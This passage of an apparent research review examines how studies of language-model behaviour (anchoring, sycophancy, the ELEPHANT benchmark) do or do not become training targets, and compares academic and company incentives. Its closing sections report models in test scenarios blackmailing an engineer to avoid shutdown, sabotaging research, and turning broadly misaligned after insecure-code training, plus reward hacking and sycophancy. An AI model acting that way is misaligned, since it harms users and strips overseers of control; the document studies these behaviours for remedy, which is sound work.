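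The ratings were still higher after positive essays than after negative ones. In the larger study, with 900 conversations, the researchers either ordered the model to write one kind of essay or told it that it could choose, though one kind would be more useful to them. The average ratings after positive and negative essays were about 1.8 standard deviations apart when the model was under orders and about 2.3 apart when it supposedly had a choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports similar results for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah el-Sisi.

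Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, offered the simpler explanation that any text in a conversation influences what the model writes next. They repeated the first, smaller study, but had the user supply the essay in some conversations. The ratings still shifted, but the first study didn't compare choice with orders, so this result doesn't explain why the supposed choice made the shift larger. In their *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues stood by their finding, offered new data and denied claiming that the model is sentient.

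Even the human effect is in doubt. In *A multilab replication of the induced compliance paradigm*, 39 labs tested 4,898 people and found no significant difference in attitudes between those who had a lot of choice about writing the essay and those who had little.

A developer can set most of this aside, because the desired behavior is fairly clear. The researchers had asked for a rating that didn't depend on the essay, so the rating shouldn't have moved. The developer could collect ratings with and without an essay and reward the model when they match. The work by Cummins and colleagues is the more useful guide to designing these exercises, because it shows that they should include text from the user as well as the model's own essays. But if a user supplies a report with new facts about Putin and asks for an opinion, the rating should move, so the model has to learn when to let what it has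 just read affect its answer.

### Anchoring, from experiment to reward

The same difficulty arises with anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 60 of these, they first asked whether the answer was above or below some figure, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for an estimate. They did this with a high and a low anchor and calculated:

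anchor index = |median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor| / |high anchor − low anchor|

Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500, and the median answers are 1,000 and 1,800. The index is 800/2,000, or 0.4. An index of zero means the anchors made no difference, and one means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a model as clearly anchored on a question if its index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant.

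The other 40 questions followed an irrelevant number. For example, one prompt mentioned that a slot machine had stopped on 114, then asked how much a pelican weighs. For these questions, the researchers measured how far the answer moved from the one the model gave without the number, as a fraction of the original answer.

The share of all questions affected by anchoring ranged from 22% for the reasoning model Qwen3-235B to 60.5% for a very small Qwen model. Irrelevant numbers had less effect on most models than related ones did. Qwen3-235B was anchored on 33.3% of the questions with related numbers but 5% of those with irrelevant ones.

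To turn a finding about anchoring into a reward, a developer would first have to decide what the right answer is. If the question has a known answer, such as a pelican's weight, ordinary accuracy rewards will work as long as some of the training prompts contain misleading numbers. But many decisions have no known answer. In the anchoring test by Malberg and colleagues, a marketing manager is allocating a budget to promote a new service, and the prompt asks, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The model picks a figure from 0% to 100%. Nobody knows the correct figure, so the developer could only reward the model for giving the same one whether or not the prompt includes the 87% question.

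Rewarding sameness gives full marks to a model that is wrong both times. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong and gave way when they were unsure, even if they were right. A developer who rewarded resistance might therefore reward misplaced confidence. Admitting ignorance might often be the best response, but Huang and colleagues told the models in their study that they couldn't refuse to answer.

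The developer would also have to decide how much the number in the prompt should count. Statistics has a standard formula for combining two independent, unbiased estimates. If the model's own estimate is m, and the number in the prompt is e, the best combined estimate is:

m + w(e − m), where w = s²/(s² + v)

Here s² is the variance of the model's errors, and v is the variance of the errors in e. The less reliable e is, the larger v is and the smaller its weight w. The weight is practically zero for the slot machine and 0.5 for an expert as reliable as the model.

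If a model followed this formula exactly, changing the anchor would move its answer by w times the change, so its anchor index would equal w. For a model listening to an expert as reliable as itself, the index would be 0.5. That is in the middle of the human range and high enough for Huang and colleagues to count the model as anchored, even though it would be responding as it should.

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested anchors that look like expert opinions and found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor an instruction to ignore the hints effectively reduced their influence on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But when a model doesn't know the answer, an expert's opinion should have some influence. The fjord question falls between the expert and the slot machine, since someone who asks whether there are more than 2,500 fjords may have had a reason to pick that number.

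With these choices made, a candidate reward for an answer a would be:

r = −|a − [m + w(e − m)]| / m

When w is zero, this is the negative of the relative change that Huang and colleagues measured. The developer should take m from a frozen copy of the model, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by changing its answer to the plain question.

This example uses invented figures. The model estimates that the pelican weighs 6 kg, and the table compares two answers, 6 kg and 9 kg. In the last two columns, a zookeeper remarks that a pelican weighed 10 kg.

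| Answer | Slot machine shows 114 (w = 0) | Zookeeper says 10 kg (w = 0.5) | Zookeeper says 10 kg (w wrongly left at 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 kg | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 9 kg | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.50 |

If the developer leaves w at zero throughout, the model learns to ignore zookeepers as well as slot machines, so someone has to set w for every training prompt. Psychologists can avoid this by using numbers that are obviously irrelevant, but users' prompts rarely make it obvious which numbers matter.

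It is also unclear how widely the training would work. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports no sign of anchoring in GPT-3 when it estimated the lengths of sequences after seeing a small or large number. The effect depends on the task, so a model that learned to ignore slot machines might still be anchored by the first offer in a salary negotiation.

Developers could make these decisions, since they make similar ones about sycophancy, where a model should change its answer for a good argument but not because the user is displeased. But the decisions take work, and nobody is complaining about anchoring. The lack of a lever explains less about framing effects, where the desired behavior is mostly consistency and Irpan and colleagues have shown how to train for something similar. A known lever makes training possible, but a company still needs a reason to use it. Wei and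 colleagues published a working lever for sycophancy in 2023, almost two years before the complaints about GPT-4o.

### ELEPHANT: from "face" to training pairs

In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman wrote about "face", the image of themselves that people try to maintain in front of others. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, turned this idea into a benchmark. The lead author, Myra Cheng, also led the experiments in which flattered people became less willing to apologize. A model can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them, and the benchmark measures four ways of doing so:

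- **Validation:** affirming the user's feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness:** hedging instead of giving clear guidance.
- **Framing:** accepting the user's assumptions without question. This is not the same as a framing effect.
- **Moral sycophancy:** siding with whichever party to a conflict is asking.

For the first three, GPT-4o labels each answer as showing the behavior or not, and the score is the model's rate minus the rate in human answers. On 3,027 requests for advice, 11 models on average validated the user in 72% of answers (compared with 22% for people), avoided direct guidance in 84% (21% for people), and accepted the user's framing in 88% (60% for people). To measure moral sycophancy, the researchers took 1,591 disputes in which Reddit readers had sided with the author and had GPT-4o retell each from the other party's side. On average, models told both parties that they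 weren't in the wrong 48% of the time. This measure doesn't require anyone to decide which party was right.

The researchers then looked for a cause in preference data. In advice conversations from three datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated the user, against 33% of rejected ones, and 58% were indirect, against 54%. The HH-RLHF dataset had small differences in the same direction. Preferred answers were no more likely to accept the user's framing, so preference data may help explain validation and indirectness, but not acceptance of the user's framing.

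Because the benchmark includes human answers, it can supply preference pairs as well as scores. For each prompt, the researchers paired a model answer that affirmed the user with one that didn't, and marked as better the one that matched the human answer on this point. They then used DPO to train versions of a small Llama model on these pairs. They also tried instructing models to be less validating or indirect when appropriate, rewriting prompts in the third person, and using models whose activations other researchers had adjusted to make them more truthful.

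The table gives results on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each figure is in percentage points above the human rate, before and after the remedy, so zero means the model matches the human rate. The comparisons are approximate because the unmodified models were tested on all 2,000 posts, while the DPO versions were tested on only 382 posts held out from training.

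| Remedy | Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | GPT-4o | 76 → 92 | 87 → 6 | 34 → −43 |
| Instruction | Llama-70B | 51 → 55 | 44 → −4 | 40 → −47 |
| Third person | GPT-4o | 76 → 32 | 87 → 43 | 34 → 41 |
| Third person | Llama-70B | 51 → 34 | 44 → 30 | 40 → 44 |
| Activations | Llama-8B | 58 → 49 | 75 → 63 | 35 → 43 |
| Activations | Llama-70B | 51 → 12 | 44 → 18 | 40 → 26 |
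| DPO on validation | Llama-8B | 58 → −3 | 75 → 32 | 35 → 23 |
| DPO on indirectness | Llama-8B | 58 → 24 | 75 → 11 | 35 → 17 |
| DPO on framing | Llama-8B | 58 → 40 | 75 → 54 | 35 → 41 |
| DPO on all three | Llama-8B | 58 → 21 | 75 → 11 | 35 → 29 |

The instruction made GPT-4o even more validating, but also made it challenge users' framing much more often than people do. Rewriting prompts in the third person helped with validation and indirectness but not framing. Adjusting activations worked fairly well on the larger model and poorly on the smaller one. DPO worked best for validation, bringing it almost to the human rate. The instruction came closest to the human rate of indirectness, with DPO close behind. Using DPO on either validation or indirectness also reduced the other.

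DPO on framing failed to improve how the model handled framing. One possible reason is that a model often can't tell whether an assumption is false without asking for more information. If someone writes that their partner doesn't care about them, the best reply may be a question, and the prewritten answer pairs used for training may contain few good replies. Moral sycophancy was also hard to reduce. After DPO on indirectness, the model sided with both parties in 75% of disputes, up from 68%. Several of the other DPO versions usually failed to give a verdict, so their low scores are weak evidence that they were less sycophantic.

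GPT-5's scores fit this pattern. OpenAI had trained it against sycophancy, and on the same Reddit posts it scored lower than GPT-4o on excess validation (45 points versus 76) and excess indirectness (25 versus 87). But it accepted users' framing slightly more often than GPT-4o. On a separate set of statements containing doubtful assumptions, it challenged the assumptions less often than any other model in the study.

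Cheng and colleagues don't claim to know how a model should ideally behave. Their scores treat human answers as the standard, but some of those answers come from Reddit, which mostly reflects American and other Western norms. Validation may also comfort one person and mislead another. A developer who used the pairs would adopt this standard. Even so, having a standard is an advantage over the cognitive-bias tests, which often lack one. Anthropic used Claude's constitution as its standard when it wrote synthetic relationship conversations to train Claude.

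### Uses for a description without a lever

Changing training isn't the only aim of researchers who describe biases. Their findings can also help people work around a bias such as anchoring. On one question in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, GPT-4's average answer was 10.00 without hints, 13.52 with one hint, 8.73 with a different hint, and 10.07 with both. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can't retrain it, but can make sure that its prompts include figures from more than one source.

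Descriptions are also useful to auditors. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) examined ELEPHANT's test of moral sycophancy and extended it to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, which was less likely to side with both parties. This finding could help someone choose between models even if no developer trains on it.

A finding that names no training lever may also help researchers find one later. Malberg and colleagues' purely descriptive tests supplied 30 of the 32 biases that Itzhak and colleagues used in their experiment on causes. Huang and colleagues copied activations from one run of a model into another to see where anchoring arises, and found that it acts mainly in the early layers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* continues this work by searching for the specific connections responsible. If researchers find them, developers might be able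 to weaken anchoring directly, though they would still have to preserve the connections that let a model use expert advice.

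## What universities reward and what AI companies act on

A psychologist who finds that irrelevant numbers sway a model's estimates can publish the result, win a grant to explain it and get tenure for the explanation. Whether any company retrains a model makes little difference to that career. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) compares how universities and companies treat research, drawing on first-hand experience of working across the two rather than on measurements. The paper is about trust and safety, the field that deals with the ways people use the internet to harm others, but most of the contrast should carry over to research on language models.

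| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| What earns promotion | Original contributions, judged by publications, citations and grants | Meeting performance targets and improving the product or revenue |
| What sets the pace | The research question, grant cycles and peer review, over months to decades | Product releases and business goals, over weeks to months |
| Who sets the agenda | Mostly the researcher | Mostly management |
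| Main audience | Academics in the same discipline | Colleagues and managers |
| Usual product | A peer-reviewed paper | An internal presentation |

An academic's work is done once reviewers accept that an effect is real and the explanation is new, but a company team still has most of its work left, because it has to turn the finding into training. Academics could do some of this work, but Menking and colleagues note that applied research is generally harder to publish.

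Companies also have reasons to avoid some findings. Evidence that a product harms people can help someone sue the company, and Menking and colleagues write that employers discourage researchers from publishing unfavorable results. Managers may also disregard internal findings that don't fit their priorities, so working at a company doesn't guarantee influence over training.

### What developers report

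In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined which tests developers consider worth publishing. They read 186 reports developers released with new models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, environmental costs, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each subject, a report scored 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

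Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of this gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They included outside papers because those papers evaluated a listed subject, but they gave a developer's report a zero for every subject it left out. Of the 186 release reports, 125 had no evaluation of bias. Judging from the published averages, the other 61 scored about 2.1 on bias, so developers who reported on it usually did so in fair detail. Universities that released their own models scored only about 0.2 points higher than companies. Thin reporting may therefore have as much to do with developing the model as with being a company.

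Reporting on bias has also declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Across all developers, the average score for bias reporting fell from about 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, the last in the study, but that figure covers just 11 models.

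The interviews suggest why. One person who works on model design at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This person also said that bias wasn't a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. A university researcher said that companies focus on toxic content as part of managing risks to their reputation.

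If these accounts are typical, someone has to connect an evaluation's score to sales or the law before companies act on the finding behind it. But only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies. The study also measures what companies report, and a company can train against a behavior without publishing a test for it. Psychologists study few of the seven subjects in models, so the results are indirect evidence about findings such as framing effects.

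### What companies study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied research papers instead of release reports. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They also searched titles and abstracts for words associated with the risks of models in everyday use, such as "persuasion" and "misinformation". To avoid counting joint papers twice, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions.

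Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with any of these risks. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' neglect to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks. The results look different when each topic is measured as a share of all the group's publications on generative AI.

| Topic | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
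|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (hallucinations, coding errors) | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behavior (sycophancy, persuasion, addiction, reward hacking) | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |

Companies wrote about accuracy at twice the rate universities did and about misinformation at a third of the rate. This is roughly what we would expect if product pressure guided the companies' research, since hallucinations and coding errors annoy paying customers, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on other people.

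Universities and AI companies devoted equally small shares of their papers to behavior. The keyword search would have missed most papers on framing or anchoring, and the sample ends a month before the GPT-4o update that made the model more flattering. Still, these figures don't support the idea that universities were producing a wealth of behavioral research that companies ignored. The companies' papers on behavior also averaged about eight times as many citations as the universities' papers, so much of the best-known work came from people who already worked for developers.

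### What outsiders cannot see

Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies have full access to users' conversations, reports of safety incidents, fine-tuning data and internal test results. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), all six developers it covers train their models on users' conversations.

Academics have found some ways around this. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses ChatGPT and Gemini histories from a data company that pays people who choose to share them. These volunteers may differ from other users, but the conversations are real. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play on Character.AI, was more limited because the company offers no data interface for researchers. The study describes how people who created chatbots wanted them to behave, but can't report what happened in the conversations.

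Universities also create barriers. *After the Award* (2026) describes a scientist whose team won an AI workspace from a provider. University policy required staff to contact the technology department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one, so the scientist had to ask whether the team could use the award.

Outsiders also can't repeat a company's training with one component removed. OpenAI could, in principle, retrain GPT-4o without the reward for thumbs-up ratings and see how much of the flattery disappeared. Academics have to run such experiments on open models, usually small ones, as Itzhak and colleagues did when they traced the origins of cognitive biases. A developer may reasonably doubt that the results apply to a far larger model trained differently.

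### Findings about models that no longer exist

Developers have often replaced a model by the time a paper about it comes out. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured this delay in 5,775 medical papers. On average, the newest model named in a paper had been out for about four months at publication in early 2023, and about 18 months in spring 2026. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the average would have reached almost 33 months, because families with no new releases keep getting older. Researchers' move to newer models offset only 56% of this aging.

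Randomized trials lagged further behind than other experiments. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the main cause is researchers' choice of models, not the slowness of trials. In their data, 62% of the trials tested a discontinued model family, while the 22 trials that named a family still in development were no further behind than other papers. But a trial that started with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and took two years would also count as testing a discontinued family, so slow research could explain more of the lag than they suggest.

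*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found a similar pattern in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but measured the lag in capability instead of time. The median paper tested a model that trailed the best one available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag is growing, though its size is uncertain because most papers don't report test dates. Among 746 papers that did, the median lag was a third as large.

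Neither study covers psychology, but psychological papers can be just as late. For example, the 2026 paper by Bini and colleagues on biased preferences and beliefs tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Some fields also give researchers little reason to keep up with new models. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them graduate students. Those who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their results with the best models, but those who studied how people interact with computers, a field closer to psychology, did not. Eight interviews are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that what universities reward varies by field.

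*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) audited 40 publications, in which the newest model was typically about nine months old, and notes that a finding isn't false just because the model studied is old. A mechanism found in one model may work the same way in its successors. But a developer needs to know whether the current model behaves as the study describes. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had released GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, so a study of GPT-5 that took 18 months to publish would appear after the newer model.

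One of the better reasons to think packaging matters is that a developer can run a working benchmark on the latest model to see whether it still has the problem. If there is only a paper about an older model, someone first has to reconstruct the experiment, and the necessary details are often missing. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on, a setting that can greatly affect the answers.

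### Why academics turn to benchmarks too

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about studies that collect data from people, such as surveys, interviews and experiments. These include the experiments in which flattery made people less willing to apologize, but not psychology tests run on a model.

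Respondents rated how useful different methods would be for studying four risks, from loss of skills to human extinction. Researchers who study AI's effects on society rated human studies 0.74 points higher than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. For technical researchers, this advantage was 0.32 points smaller. They still rated human studies as more useful for serious, current risks, but the survey's statistical model implies that they slightly preferred the alternatives when a risk was both minor and distant. Technical researchers also collaborated with other disciplines less often.

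Cost also favors computational work over studies of people. One interviewee had planned a neuroscience study of people working with AI, at an estimated cost of $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's estimates for very different projects, and an online survey costs far less than a neuroscience experiment, but even a much smaller difference would matter to a graduate student. The second interviewee described a colleague who ran large studies of people and wanted to go back to benchmarks because a few months' work would produce a good result. A doctoral student said their adviser just wanted to beat benchmarks, so the student added other questions to the project while keeping it looking like ordinary AI research.

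Some human studies do receive large grants. The psychologist Louis Tay has $3.5 million from the John Templeton Foundation to study how conversational AI affects well-being and character, according to the introduction to *Psychological Sciences researcher* (2025), a commentary Tay wrote with two colleagues.

Academics also face pressure to produce benchmarks, so the usual division between academics who explain and companies that measure is too simple. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports explosive growth in benchmark papers between 2020 and 2025, due partly to academic interest in fairness, ethics and robustness. If labs prioritize as few evaluations as Nathan Lambert estimates, most of these new benchmarks can't be among them, and packaging a finding as an evaluation isn't enough to make it a training target.

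Many benchmarks also have low-quality code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), which examines safety benchmarks, attributes this to the academic reward system. Reviewers judge whether the research is new and important, but don't check whether anyone else can run the software. Even good code may stop working as other programs change, and by then the researchers may have moved to another project or run out of funding. These benchmarks are in the right format for a developer but still take engineering work to use.

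Some social scientists have built benchmarks to influence developers. In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) combined 27 French datasets into a benchmark because they wanted future models to do better at tasks from their disciplines. One task is to distinguish hateful messages to politicians from critical ones. These tasks test ability, so they don't show whether the approach would work for a habit such as flattery.

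Chatelain and colleagues also explain why benchmarks like theirs are rare. Social scientists disagree about how to define concepts such as populism or social class, and often build a new measure for each question. Well-developed tests tend to cover social tasks with obvious commercial uses, such as detecting hate speech or judging whether a text is positive or negative. Commercial demand therefore affects both which tests exist and which ones companies adopt.

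### Tests and people that cross the divide

Developers do use tests from outside. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that recent reports on leading models favor the science test GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the reasoning test ARC-AGI. Outsiders led the work on all three. But all three test ability, and a high score helps sell a model. Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out a test for strategic reasons.

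AI companies also adopt outside behavioral tests, but less often. OpenAI ran AbstentionBench on GPT-5, and Anthropic runs the honesty test MASK on Claude, but neither company has published anything showing that these tests led it to change its training.

Joint work, such as OpenAI's with MIT and with clinicians, has had more visible effects. The clinicians supplied example answers and ratings that a training team could use directly, without having to persuade a journal that their work was original. But most of this joint work followed complaints and press reports, so it is better evidence that outside experts can shape a remedy than that they can get a company to address a problem in the first place.

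Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities, but noted that researchers constantly move between the two. These moves probably spread more knowledge than joint papers do. Companies also employ their own behavioral researchers, as Anthropic did for its work on sycophancy.

Even researchers who work at an AI company have limited influence over what it trains its models to do. Antena 3's *Un start-up de inteligență artificială, evaluat la miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian report based on a *New York Times* article, describes Andi Peng, who worked on an Anthropic team that tried to keep the company's models from lying or harming users' mental health. Peng left because Anthropic was training its models to work autonomously, and co-founded Humans&, a company that aims to build AI to support people instead of replacing them. Peng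 could work on how the models treated users, but evidently couldn't change what Anthropic was training them for.

### Incentives, access or method?

Differences in method seem to explain the least, because academics already write many automatic tests, including some for cognitive biases. Method is a bigger obstacle when nobody knows how to measure something well. Reuel and colleagues give this as a reason for the sparse reporting on privacy and the treatment of data workers.

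Access matters most for behaviors that emerge in real use. Nobody outside OpenAI could have estimated how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. But framing effects and anchoring show up in ordinary prompts, which anyone can send to a model. As far as outsiders can tell, researchers inside the companies haven't dealt with these biases, even though they can see the conversations and alter the training, which suggests that access isn't the main obstacle.

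Reporting on environmental costs isn't about behavior, but it helps separate incentives from the other two explanations, access and method. Developers have much of the data, and some used to publish it. In the comparison by Reuel and colleagues, Meta's reports averaged 2.75 out of 3 on environmental costs, the highest score for any developer on any subject. Yet environmental reporting across the industry fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. An interviewee at a for-profit company said the environment had become a touchy subject and companies didn't want to look bad. Neither access nor method got worse in a way that would explain the fall, so a change in incentives is the most likely cause.

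Incentives explain less of what happens at universities. Bo and colleagues asked how much various obstacles had hindered research with people, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, but the effect on publications averaged only 1.0 and the effect on careers 0.93. These ratings may understate the influence of career concerns. Researchers who have absorbed their field's preference for computational work may not think of it as an obstacle, and academics are short of time partly because of everything else their universities expect. At face value, the ratings suggest that more money and staff would help human studies more than new promotion rules would, although a company would still need its own reason to train on the results.

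## Changes to training that did not begin with an evaluation

Companies sometimes change how they train a model when they have received neither a benchmark nor a customer complaint. One well-documented case would refute the claim that findings become training targets only through benchmarks or complaints. Several candidates exist, but most involved a test at some point, so it matters whether the test started the change or only checked it.

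### Written principles

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave and train their models on it. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, first published in 2024. Anthropic's is the constitution that Claude graders used in the work on relationship advice. Its January 2026 version is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec usually describes behavior up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. Most revisions come from public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in policy, or new products and abilities, none of which has to be a score. For an earlier version, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to review model behavior and proposed rules, and it changed some of the text in response. A rule can also make up for a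 known weakness. For example, the Spec once included an instruction to show work before answering a hard calculation, which newer models learn to do through reinforcement learning anyway.

Anthropic's constitution enters training more directly. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write training texts that teach the constitution, conversations where it might apply, and answers that fit it, and to rank possible answers. Because the model doing the ranking is given the principles, nobody has to write a separate scoring rule for each behavior. Anthropic asked outside experts for comments while writing the document, and it expects to consult psychologists, among others, about future versions. In principle, then, a psychologist could influence Claude's training by getting a paragraph changed.

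These documents show that a training target can begin as prose, and a finding could influence training by prompting a revision to them. But they set out principles for how a model should behave, not findings about how it does behave, and neither company seems to have published a case in which a particular study led to a revision that then changed a model.

A written rule can also have little effect by itself. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that it needed strong evaluations to support its principles.

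### Teaching Claude why

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, acting as agents in fictional scenarios, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown, which the company called agentic misalignment. Anthropic had seen no sign of this behavior in real use, so the finding did not come from a product complaint.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains what Anthropic did about the problem. Claude 4 was the first model family that the company assessed for misaligned behavior during training, and the problem surfaced in that assessment. Testing therefore came before the change to training, but no one could tell from the result what to change.

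The researchers considered three possible causes: safety training accidentally rewarded the behavior, training on other skills encouraged it, or safety training had a gap. They now think the cause was mainly a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chats without tools, and they think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is close to what Hagendorff and colleagues meant by machine psychology.

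They then compared training data. The test scenarios were honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a model into acting unethically. The rates below are averages over three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
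| Similar honeypots, with answers that resist the temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | not given | 19% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so they look little like the test. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, so the quality of the reasoning evidently mattered more than the topic.

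Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Another 12,000 or so stories portrayed good "mental health", with characters who set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Adding them reduced misaligned behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic thus put ideas from human psychology into training data although nobody had built a test of Claude's mental health. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge, however, that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

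Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. From Opus 4.5 on, it used the broader methods and kept the honeypots as a check. This is a good counterexample to the idea that developers change a behavior by rewarding a better score on it, but it does little to show that change can happen without some kind of test coming first. The people who ran the test also worked for Anthropic.

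### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

A stronger counterexample began with a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security holes without warning the user. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers used the term emergent misalignment for this effect, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general.

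The researchers measured the effect with a few open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But a control condition in the study was more useful for anyone training a model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The educational examples also contained insecure code, so the apparent reason for writing it made the difference.

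In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction to the training examples that asked for the unwanted trait, then left the instruction out when they used the model. In their simplest demonstration, every example answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

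They propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model as a whole. Language models usually learn from examples by reducing a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the example answer. For example, a model might choose Spanish with probability 0.001 if nobody asked for it and 0.9 if told to (these figures are invented).

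- Without the instruction, the loss from that choice is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, and training pushes the model hard toward Spanish.
- With the instruction, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, and there is little left to learn.

The capitals are just as surprising in both cases, so the model still learns those.

Tan and colleagues found that the instruction has to describe the trait. A placebo instruction about writing code, similar in form but with no mention of errors, did not prevent emergent misalignment. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task.

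Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, developed the same method in parallel and also titled their paper *Inoculation Prompting*. They wanted to limit sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the grader to earn reward) when a better grader would be too expensive or impossible to build. The method therefore suits behaviors that a developer can describe but can't score well.

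Anthropic has used this technique to train commercial models, according to Dubiński and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues. This is probably the best public evidence against the claim that behavioral findings become training targets only when packaged as evaluations. The change was an instruction in the training prompts, and it did not require rewarding the model for being less misaligned. The original finding did come with test questions, which showed that the problem existed, but the remedy depended on knowing that the apparent reason for a behavior affects how far it spreads.

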